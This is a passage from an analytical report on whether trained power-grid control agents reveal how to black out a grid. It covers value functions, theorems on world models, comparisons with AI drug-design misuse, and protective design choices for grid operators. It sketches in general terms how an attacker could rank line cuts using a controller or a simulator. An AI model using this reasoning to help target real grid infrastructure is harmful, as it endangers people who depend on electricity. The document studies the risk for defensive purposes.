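The policy picks actions from the library and only has to give good ones a high probability. An action can get a low probability because it is dangerous or because it is pointless. In stressed states, the PPO agent that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained never used 70 of its 219 actions. Some of these might black out the grid if used, and others might change almost nothing.

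The organisers supply a simulator that can compute the effect of losing any line. It works just as well for an agent that has never trained, so access to it is not evidence that learning to run a grid teaches an agent about failure.

That leaves the value function, which comes from training and can cover bad actions as well as good ones.

### Ranking line cuts with a value function

L2RPN operators can disconnect lines. In the set-up that Pan and colleagues describe, an operator can attach a line to either busbar or to neither. A value function Q(*s*, *a*) can therefore include an estimate for the action "open line ℓ", and an attacker could use it by looking for the lowest value instead of the highest:

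$$\ell^* = \arg\min_{\ell}\; Q_\pi(s, \text{open } \ell)$$

PPO agents estimate only the value of a state, V(*s*), but an attacker could simulate the loss of each line and compare the values of the resulting states. KAIST's afterstate values would work the same way.

The trouble is that the attacker needs the low values to be accurate, while the agent's performance depends only on which value is highest. Take the hub with two lines to a town, in the quiet hour, when losing X blacks out the town and losing Y does no harm. Suppose that two agents earn one point for each step survived, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that no value can exceed 100. Their estimates are:

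| Action | Result | Agent 1's estimate | Agent 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Highest loading stays at 0.75 | 95 | 95 |
| Split the hub, A with X and B with Y | Highest loading falls to 0.62 | 93 | 93 |
| Open Y | X rises to 0.92 | 85 | 30 |
| Open X | Y rises to 1.50 and trips, and the town loses power | 3 | 60 |

Both agents do nothing, so they get the same score. An attacker using Agent 1's estimates would cut X and black out the town, while one using Agent 2's estimates would cut Y and the town would keep its power. To run the hub, an agent only needs to know that opening either line is worth less than 95.

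Agents also get little chance to correct errors like Agent 2's. They try many bad actions early in training but fewer as they improve, so their estimates for those actions come mostly from when they handled the consequences badly. If the library has no line openings, the agent never learns a value for opening a line. An opponent that cuts lines helps, because the agent must then run the grid without them, but the 2020 opponent cut only ten of the 59 lines.

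Even an accurate Q can mislead an attacker. It estimates the reward if the agent opens the line itself and then follows its own policy, which may well include reconnecting the line a few steps later, whereas the 2020 opponent kept a line out for four hours. Suppose losing a certain line does no harm now but would bring down the grid when demand peaks in two hours. An agent that opened the line would have closed it again by then, so the action could have a value close to 100. If an opponent holds the line open until the grid fails, the agent collects 24 points, worth about 21 after discounting. An attacker relying on Q would rank this cut among the harmless ones. A state value could avoid the error if the state includes the time until the line can be reconnected, as it does for Dmitruka and Freivalds' agent.

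That agent's value function predicted rewards poorly, however. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in actual rewards that its predictions account for, started near zero and reached only about 0.15, though some of the remaining variation was probably unpredictable. The agent still survived more than twice as long as one that did nothing. PPO uses the value function to judge whether an action went better than expected, so a poor value function can slow learning without preventing it.

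Pan and colleagues had similar trouble with a method based on action values. They found that PPO worked better and attributed this to the huge number of combinations of states and actions. The evolutionary training that improved Baidu's agent did not need a value function.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest formal argument that competence requires a model is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the title were true of L2RPN agents, a program that kept a grid running would have to be a model of the grid, and a good model would include the ways the grid can fail.

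Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. It also assumes that the regulator knows the full state of the system, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026). In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that Conant and Ashby count a deterministic policy as a model even if it picks the same action in every state.

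The do-nothing agent in L2RPN regulates the grid successfully in some weeks, but nobody could learn anything about a line from its behaviour.

Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start within some set of acceptable states and never leave that set. An observer can interpret any such agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as its sensors receive input. But the theorem allows these beliefs to be trivial. The do-nothing agent has only one internal state, so an observer could credit it with a single unchanging belief, that the grid can be left alone.

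### Robust agents and causal models

An agent's *regret* is how far its performance falls short of the best possible. Suppose an agent keeps its regret low however someone interferes with its environment, for example by forcing one variable to a new value. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, for almost all environments, one can then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices, including which variables affect which and how strongly. When the regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

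Cutting a line is an interference of this kind, but the theorem requires low regret under interference with every variable that affects the outcome. On the 36-substation grid, that would mean all 59 lines and every generator and load. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment, and every switching action changes the flows. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such tasks, and that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, though less. An agent that coped almost perfectly with the 2020 opponent might therefore have to know a good deal about the ten lines the opponent cut, but no agent came close to coping that well.

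The proof also relies on a kind of uncertainty that L2RPN agents seldom face. It involves an agent that knows only the odds of two different changes, and the odds at which the agent's best choice switches show how much the choice matters under each change. An L2RPN agent usually acts after seeing which line is out, so it does not have to weigh one possible cut against another. It would have to do that to prepare for a cut, but most of the 2020 agents seem to have relied on repairing the damage afterwards.

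### General agents and world models

Richens and colleagues studied agents that can pursue many goals. Such an agent receives a goal along with the state, for example "reach state A, then state B". Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* steps of this kind, the agent is at least 1 − *δ* times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. One can then estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another using only the agent's choices, with an error of at most

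$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof shows how to extract the estimate. The agent has to take an action *n* times in the same state, and it can choose as its goal either getting a certain result at most *r* times or getting it more than *r* times. A capable agent picks the more likely goal. As *r* increases, its choice switches when *r* is close to *nP*, where *P* is the probability of that result, so dividing *r* by *n* at the switch gives an estimate of *P*.

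If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible at goals with 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. For an agent a quarter as likely to succeed as that one, the bound is 0.2. If the result is certain, the bound is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions would therefore have to encode the predictable effects of opening any line it could open, and someone could recover them by setting the right goals. This is the best argument that an agent competent at running a grid must also know how it can fail.

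The error bound is less useful for rare events. The 2020 opponent cut one of ten lines each day, so a given line on its list had an average chance of 1 in 2,880 of going out at the next step. For an agent that is perfect at 51-step goals, the error bound is about 11 times this probability, so the agent could treat the cut as impossible. The bound falls below the probability only when the goals have nearly 5,800 steps.

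The larger problem is that L2RPN agents do not meet the conditions:

| The theorem assumes | In L2RPN |
|---|---|
| The agent does well at many different goals | Each agent has one goal, to keep the grid running at low cost |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | A blackout ends the episode |
| The agent sees the complete state | It sees the whole grid, but not future demand or the opponent's plans |
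| The number of states is finite | Flows and demand vary continuously, though one could round them |
| The same action in the same state always has the same odds | This holds only if the state includes the time and the opponent's schedule |

The proof is hard to apply to blackouts because it requires the agent to return to the same state and repeat the action. An agent that causes a blackout by opening X in the quiet hour can't do this. Counting a restart as part of the environment could fix the problem, but the agent would still have only one goal.

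Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results does not need to encode any transition probabilities. Many L2RPN agents choose actions by simulating one step ahead, so they can rely on the simulator for the transitions instead of learning them.

An agent may encode a model even if it doesn't meet every condition. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. But these agents had learned from random actions, so they had seen bad actions in proportion to how many there were. An L2RPN agent spends most of its later training on actions it already prefers.

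*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops several of the assumptions. Its agents may choose partly at random, see only part of the state and fail at some goals, as long as their average regret is low. In the proof, each goal is a bet on a yes-or-no question. If one answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right and the agent does 10 per cent worse than it could, it must be betting on the other answer 15 per cent of the time. Agents with low regret therefore have to recognise when one bet is clearly better. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

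Most L2RPN editions did not test whether an agent could tell which line loss would be worst. The 2023 edition came closest, because an alert is in effect a prediction that the agent will not survive the loss of a particular line. An agent with low regret on alerts would have to distinguish dangerous line losses from harmless ones. But the theorem applies to the agent as a whole, so all of that knowledge could be in its simulator.

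### What an agent with one goal can leave out

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study a case closer to L2RPN in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent maximises a single reward. They calculate how much someone who knows nothing about an environment would learn from seeing its best policy. With *n* states and *m* possible actions in each, the answer is exactly

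$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

Picking out one action from *m* takes log₂ *m* bits per state, or 3 bits for the eight arrangements of the hub. Ranking all eight from best to worst would take 15.3 bits if every order were equally likely. With Huawei's library of 208 actions, picking out the best takes 7.7 bits and ranking all of them takes about 1,300.

This result applies only to optimal policies in fully observable environments, and real observers would start with some knowledge because they know the circuit laws. Still, it suggests how little a policy has to reveal about the actions it never takes.

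A similar argument applies to agents that learn a model in order to plan. Such an agent uses its model to calculate updates of the form

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

where *v* is its current estimate of the value of each state and *s*′ is the next state under policy π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* if they give the same updates for all the policies and value estimates that the agent uses. For that agent, the two models are interchangeable.

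Suppose an agent at the hub only considers policies that keep X in service. One model correctly predicts that opening X would black out the town, while another predicts that it would have no effect. The two models are value equivalent for this agent, so it will run the hub equally well with either. Grimm and colleagues regard such omissions as an advantage because they let an agent use its limited capacity for what matters to its decisions.

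They also prove that if an agent considers fewer independent policies than there are actions, the updates cannot determine the effects of all the actions. As the agent considers more policies and value estimates, fewer models produce the same updates as the true model, until only the true model is left. This fits the theorem about general agents, under which an agent must know more about the grid to pursue more varied goals.

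He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested a model of this kind in *What model does MuZero learn?* MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model to predict rewards and values rather than the next state itself. They trained it on two control problems and the video game Breakout. The model was less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected its training data. A policy for causing blackouts would differ greatly from one for preventing them. This is only indirect evidence about L2RPN, because the tree-search agents there use Grid2Op's simulator instead of a learned model.

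Designers can teach an agent about bad actions by training it on simulated loadings for every action, as Dogoulis and Cordy did and as Hassouna and colleagues did. Ranking the actions from highest to lowest predicted loading would then put the most harmful first. The accuracy of the predictions for those actions hardly affects how well the agent runs the grid, so a high score would not show whether the ranking was right. Other agents have reached high scores without this training.

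### Three claims about what a controller knows

Saying that a controller "knows" how to make its grid fail could mean that it represents the critical lines internally, that someone could extract that information from it, or that using the controller makes an attacker easier to train. The evidence differs for each meaning.

There is little evidence that L2RPN controllers represent critical lines. Baidu's agent left the grid better prepared for line outages, as measured by the N-1 reward, but a general habit of leaving spare capacity could explain that. The best agents of 2021 often predicted blackouts but nearly always named the wrong zone. The value functions trained for the 2026 entry did little better than chance, although they ranked actions before an outage rather than the outages themselves.

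Dmitruka and Freivalds' decision tree, which outperformed the neural network it copied, shows that a fairly competent controller can do without such a representation. The tree has only 199 nodes, few enough to inspect in full. About 90 per cent of its training samples reach the same leaf, which splits one particular substation. The tree outputs an action but doesn't estimate how bad the alternatives would be. However, the grid was small and had no opponent, and a controller that had to survive an opponent's line cuts might need to learn more.

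Identifying critical lines from a controller is harder than showing that it represents them, because the information could be spread across thousands of parameters. The method in Richens and colleagues' proof needs no access to the parameters, but it works only on agents that accept many goals. Nobody appears to have ranked a grid's lines using a trained L2RPN controller's value function and checked the ranking against simulated line outages.

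Dmitruka and Freivalds' network depended heavily on the loading of one line, but that could just be the line that overloads most often. At the hub, an agent would benefit from watching Y, which overloads first, but in the quiet hour the critical line is X.

There is better evidence that a strong controller helps to train an attacker. Pan and colleagues' attackers did more damage to other strong agents after training against a strong agent than after training against a weak one. But the attacker only needed to run the controller, not examine its parameters, so a controller can help in this way even if it has no internal representation of critical lines. To test whether the controller's own knowledge helps, researchers could start one attacker from the controller's trained network and another from random parameters, then compare how quickly they learn.

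### The drug-design comparison

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe how they made a drug-design program harmful by reversing part of its objective. The program rewarded molecules for predicted activity against a disease and penalised them for predicted toxicity, and the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. Nobody synthesised or tested the new ones.

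Pan and colleagues' attacker receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed. An agent that relies on simulation could be turned into an attacker with an even smaller change, by having it choose the action with the highest maximum loading instead of the lowest.

The comparison with Urbina and colleagues' program fails for the learned policy. Their program had a component that scored molecules for toxicity, because its designers wanted to avoid toxic ones. The nearest equivalent in an L2RPN agent is the simulator, or a network trained to imitate it, and the policy has no such component. Reversing the policy of Dmitruka and Freivalds' agent by taking the least probable action could produce any of the 70 or so actions it never used, harmful or not. Pan and colleagues had to train a new policy to get an attacker.

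A finding that a molecule is toxic also applies more widely than a finding that a line is critical, because toxicity doesn't change from city to city, while a line may be critical only on one grid at one hour. But a simulator can confirm a simulated blackout at once, while a prediction of toxicity remains uncertain until it is tested in a laboratory.

Responding to the chemistry result in *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. A similar objection applies to grids, because someone with an accurate grid model can already rank line outages without a trained agent.

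## What would a trained controller tell an attacker that a grid model does not?

An attacker who already had a detailed, current model of the grid would learn very little from a trained controller. The controller could add a record of the remedies that operators rely on and serve as a realistic opponent for training an attacker. Both uses would be limited to one grid, and the attacker could reproduce much of either with the model.

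### What a grid model already provides

With a grid model and a power-flow program, anyone can simulate the loss of each line and rank the results. Operators do this all day because the N-1 rule requires it. TenneT runs these checks on PowSyBl, an open-source program that RTE maintains. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026) reports that TenneT's new system cut the calculation time from minutes to seconds. Optimisation methods can also search for damaging combinations of outages.

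The software is free to download but does not include a model of any operator's grid. An attacker would still need that model, including its line limits, switch positions and recent flows.

### What a controller could add

A trained network can choose an action much faster than a search can. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, trained networks to copy two simulation-based experts on a 14-substation grid. Their best network picked an action in about 4 milliseconds, while the expert that checks every line loss took 4.7 seconds. The extra speed matters to an operator with minutes to respond, but much less to an attacker who can prepare in advance. The network also doesn't identify the worst outage, because it only predicts a remedy.

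Simulation is also catching up with trained controllers in speed. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program that tests tens of thousands of grid arrangements per second on a graphics processor.

The most dangerous outage changes from hour to hour, and training covers many different hours, but a controller still needs the present state of the grid as input. An attacker who had that could put it straight into the grid model. A controller may not help much in predicting the coming evening either, because the value functions that Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained could barely predict which actions would leave the grid running hours later. The records of demand and generation used for training would probably be more useful to an attacker than the controller.

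The record of remedies is a more serious addition. A grid model includes the switches but not the operators' habits. Someone who knew which remedies operators planned to use could work out which outages they were least prepared for.

An outsider could reconstruct part of that record, though. Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, trained agents on a 14-substation grid using ten representations of the grid, plus a plain network for comparison. The agents acted mostly at the same three substations whatever the representation, and Dmitruka and Freivalds' agent also acted most often at two of these. All of the study's agents chose from the same action list, which explains some of the agreement. Still, someone with the grid model could probably train a new agent that acts mostly at similar substations. Human operators'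 habits would be harder to guess, because they also depend on experience and on practical matters such as which switches staff can operate remotely.

An attacker could also practise against a stolen controller, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a strong controller is better for this than a weak one. But the attacker would need a simulator of the same grid to run it, and could use that simulator to train a substitute. Stealing the original would save work and match the real defence more closely, though only partially if people make the final decision.

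### Why a controller is tied to its grid

A plain neural network has a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Its 57th output might stand for one arrangement of one substation, which has no counterpart on another grid. Even a new line on the same grid adds inputs and new arrangements at the substations at both ends, so the designers have to change the network and retrain it.

A graph neural network avoids part of this problem by applying the same calculation to every element of the grid. In the simpler of de Jong and colleagues' two versions, each layer updates the numbers *h*<sub>*u*</sub> that describe element *u* as follows:

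$$h_u' = \sigma\Big(W_{\text{self}}\,h_u + W_{\text{neighbour}}\sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v + b\Big)$$

Here *N*(*u*) is the set of elements connected to *u*, *σ* is a simple non-linear function, and *W* and *b* are weights learned in training. Every element uses the same weights, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the grid. The last layer produces one number per element, which indicates whether to move that element to the other busbar. The same network could produce 56 numbers for the 14-substation grid and 177 for the 36-substation one.

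In this simpler version, elements at a substation are connected only if they share a busbar. After a split, the neural network gets no direct information about what is on the other busbar when choosing whether to move an element there. De Jong and colleagues' second version adds links between the two busbars.

They trained the networks on the complete grid and on six versions with one line missing, then tested them with either of two other lines missing:

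| Network | Matches the expert, familiar grids | Matches the expert, unfamiliar outages | Days completed, unfamiliar outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% |
| Graph, simpler version | 73.0% | 61.1% | 86.1% |
| Graph, with links between busbars | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% |
| Same, trained on those two outages | – | 80.7% | 92.7% |

The plain network's accuracy fell by more than half, but it still completed 84 per cent of the days, compared with 54 per cent for doing nothing. Often more than one action works. The graph networks performed better on the unfamiliar outages, but not as well as a graph network trained on those outages.

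The transfer was to the same small grid with a different line missing, a much smaller change than switching to another grid. De Jong and colleagues also replaced each prediction with the nearest action on a list made for that version of the grid.

Degenkolb and colleagues didn't test transfer between grids, and their design would make such transfer difficult. Their graph networks average the descriptions of all the elements into one summary of the grid and pass it to a plain network, which picks from a fixed list of actions. The fixed list ties the controller to one grid, even if the earlier layers could work on others.

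The most compact graph, with one node per busbar in use, completed 96.7 per cent of the test episodes, while the most detailed one completed 86.7 per cent. The plain network averaged 92.9 per cent and varied most between training runs. Linking the two busbars did not help here, as agents with the links completed 93.3 per cent and agents without them 96.2 per cent. The plain layers at the end may explain this, because de Jong and colleagues suspect that such layers make up for the missing links.

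Some evidence suggests that graph networks can handle new grids. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) concludes that they do better than fully connected networks on unfamiliar topologies and on grids of different sizes. In *Power Flow Balancing with Decentralized Graph Neural Networks*, Hansen, Anfinsen and Bianchi (2021) found that training a network on several grids at once improved its results on grids it had not seen. But their network predicted currents and power injections, which follow the same circuit laws on every grid, and a power-flow program already contains those laws.

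This limits what an attacker could gain from a controller that works on many grids. Such a controller needs the new grid's layout and state as input, and anyone who has those can come close to simulating the outages directly. A controller that works on only one grid could contain more specific information, but that information would be useless on other grids.

The agents trained for L2RPN are specific to invented grids. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on Grid2Op with RTE's participation. It states that the benchmark's data are public and synthetic and do not copy any security-critical infrastructure, and that agents trained on it cannot be deployed directly on a real grid.

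### How close this is to real control rooms

By late 2026, operators of real grids were using or testing several programs that recommend switching actions. The best-documented programs search for actions with a power-flow model instead of using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and people decide whether to follow the recommendations.

TenneT already has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version that covers nine substations and uses TenneT's operational grid models and forecasts. Each evening, it shows operators several switching plans for the next day, with different trade-offs. Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, describes such tools as still limited to assistance,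 with recommendations going only from the program to the operator.

Westerbeck and colleagues' program comes from Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany. Planners at two European operators are evaluating it on real operational data. The larger of the two test models has 1,526 lines and other branches, 752 outage cases and more than 168,000 possible substation actions. The program mutates and recombines arrangements, keeps the best of each kind, and checks a selection with a full AC calculation. It finishes within 15 minutes, leaving time for a person to review its proposals.

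RTE has used PowSyBl across its operations, but it does not appear to have put a reinforcement learning controller in charge of any part of its grid. Its published projects concern tools that assist operators. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) presents InteractiveAI, an open-source operator-support platform that RTE helped to develop. RTE's internship advertisement *Stage* describes a language-model assistant that would run a simple study step by step, test remedies and recommend one to an operator. AI4REALNET planned to combine its software components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, but no results appear to be public.

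NESO, the British system operator, counted 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States that use partly developed switching tools. Most of these tools are for planning within the day or a day ahead, and support staff run the simulations and advise the operators. NESO considers the technology at an early stage and estimates that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years.

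Some grid switching is already automatic. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, a page by the Idaho National Laboratory, notes that grids use switching in corrective schemes. Engineers program these schemes in advance for particular events, so they involve no learned policy.

Someone who stole one of the documented tools today would therefore get a search program, and the code for Elia Group's tool is already public. The grid data would be the valuable part of the theft.

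### General AI agents that run grid studies

An attacker might not need a specialised program. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) tested AI agents on 519 engineering tasks, using networks of up to 9,241 nodes. Half of the score required both a correct answer and records showing that the agent had run the right study. Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding agent, scored 99.4 per cent with only a command line, Python and the network file. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 85.4 per cent, and the paper's own specialised system scored 99.9 per cent.

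Huang and colleagues work for the company that makes the specialised system, so they had no reason to favour its rivals. Codex CLI failed only 23 tasks, 19 of them on networks with more than 2,000 nodes. The best language model without tools scored 41 per cent, which shows how much the agents relied on running power-flow software.

Of the 519 tasks, 15 involved screening single outages and seven involved choosing switching actions after double outages. Seven tasks are too few to show that a coding agent could replace a trained controller, and none of the 519 required running a grid for a week. But a general agent can now do much of the work of ranking single outages that used to require an engineer.

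Agents do less well when they have to choose which simulations to run. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to find the 20 most severe double outages among 1,035 on a standard 39-node test grid, using at most 80 simulations. GPT-5.5 found 30 per cent of them on average, compared with 52 per cent for a simple rule based on line loadings and 8 per cent for random choice. Newer models may do better, but on a grid this small, simulating all 1,035 cases finds all 20 without any judgement.

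General agents thus make a specialised controller less important for finding weak points. An attacker using a general agent would need less skill but would still need a grid model, so protecting the grid model matters more than before.

### Design choices and what they cost

One way to limit what a stolen controller could reveal is to give each controller only part of the grid. Marchesini and colleagues tested this with agents that each control one region and, in the decentralised setting, observe only that region and its connections to neighbours. The figures below are the average share of each episode that the agents survived on two years of test data:

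| Task | Do nothing | Regional agents | One agent for the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, 14 substations | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Redispatch, curtailment and storage, 118 substations | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

On the small grid, the regional agents did much better than the single agent, but this probably does not reflect a general advantage of regional control. Degenkolb and colleagues' single agents survived more than 90 per cent of the steps on a 14-substation grid, though with a different action list and set-up. On the 118-substation grid, neither regional agents nor a single agent learned to control the topology. Actions that relieved one region often overloaded distant lines, which the acting agent could not observe.

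The separation was also incomplete. In the redispatch task, one of the "regional" agents observes the whole grid and adjusts generators across it. The training method, a multi-agent form of PPO, can use a value function with information from every region. The agents don't need that value function after training, so an operator could delete it or store it separately. Otherwise, an attacker who stole the training files would defeat much of the purpose of dividing the grid.

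Using a short action library is another way to reduce what a controller contains. The list GridOptions gives operators excludes any arrangement in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. TenneT went further in the first deployment and used a fixed shortlist of plans, updated about once a month, because new plans every day would have taken too long to compute and too much effort to understand. Bastianel and colleagues also recommend choosing a few arrangements in advance for different wind and demand conditions, to avoid the risks of deciding on switching in real time.

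But a short list is easier to read than a neural network. It shows which remedies operators expect to use, and if it changes only once a month, a stolen copy stays useful to an attacker for weeks. Operators also lose any unusual remedy that isn't on the list. A short list still makes sense for reliability and ease of use, but operators should treat it as confidential.

The simulator, grid model and training data need at least as much protection as the controller's weights. So do the intermediate results, which are easy to overlook. Westerbeck and colleagues' program saves time by recording the 20 worst outages for each promising arrangement and checking those first with the full AC model. The GridOptions dashboard lets operators inspect the results of every simulated outage for a given hour. An attacker would learn more from such records than from a policy that only recommends remedies, because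 the records rank the failures.

Protecting all this also has drawbacks. Operators have to exchange grid models to keep an interconnected system safe, and TenneT's security checks use foreign grid models as well as its own. Restricting access could slow those checks or leave them with outdated data. It also makes research harder to verify, as with Donkiewicz and colleagues' results on the German grid. RTE has avoided much of this conflict with L2RPN by publishing code and synthetic grids while keeping real grid models private, but tests on synthetic grids don't establish how well the methods work on a real one.
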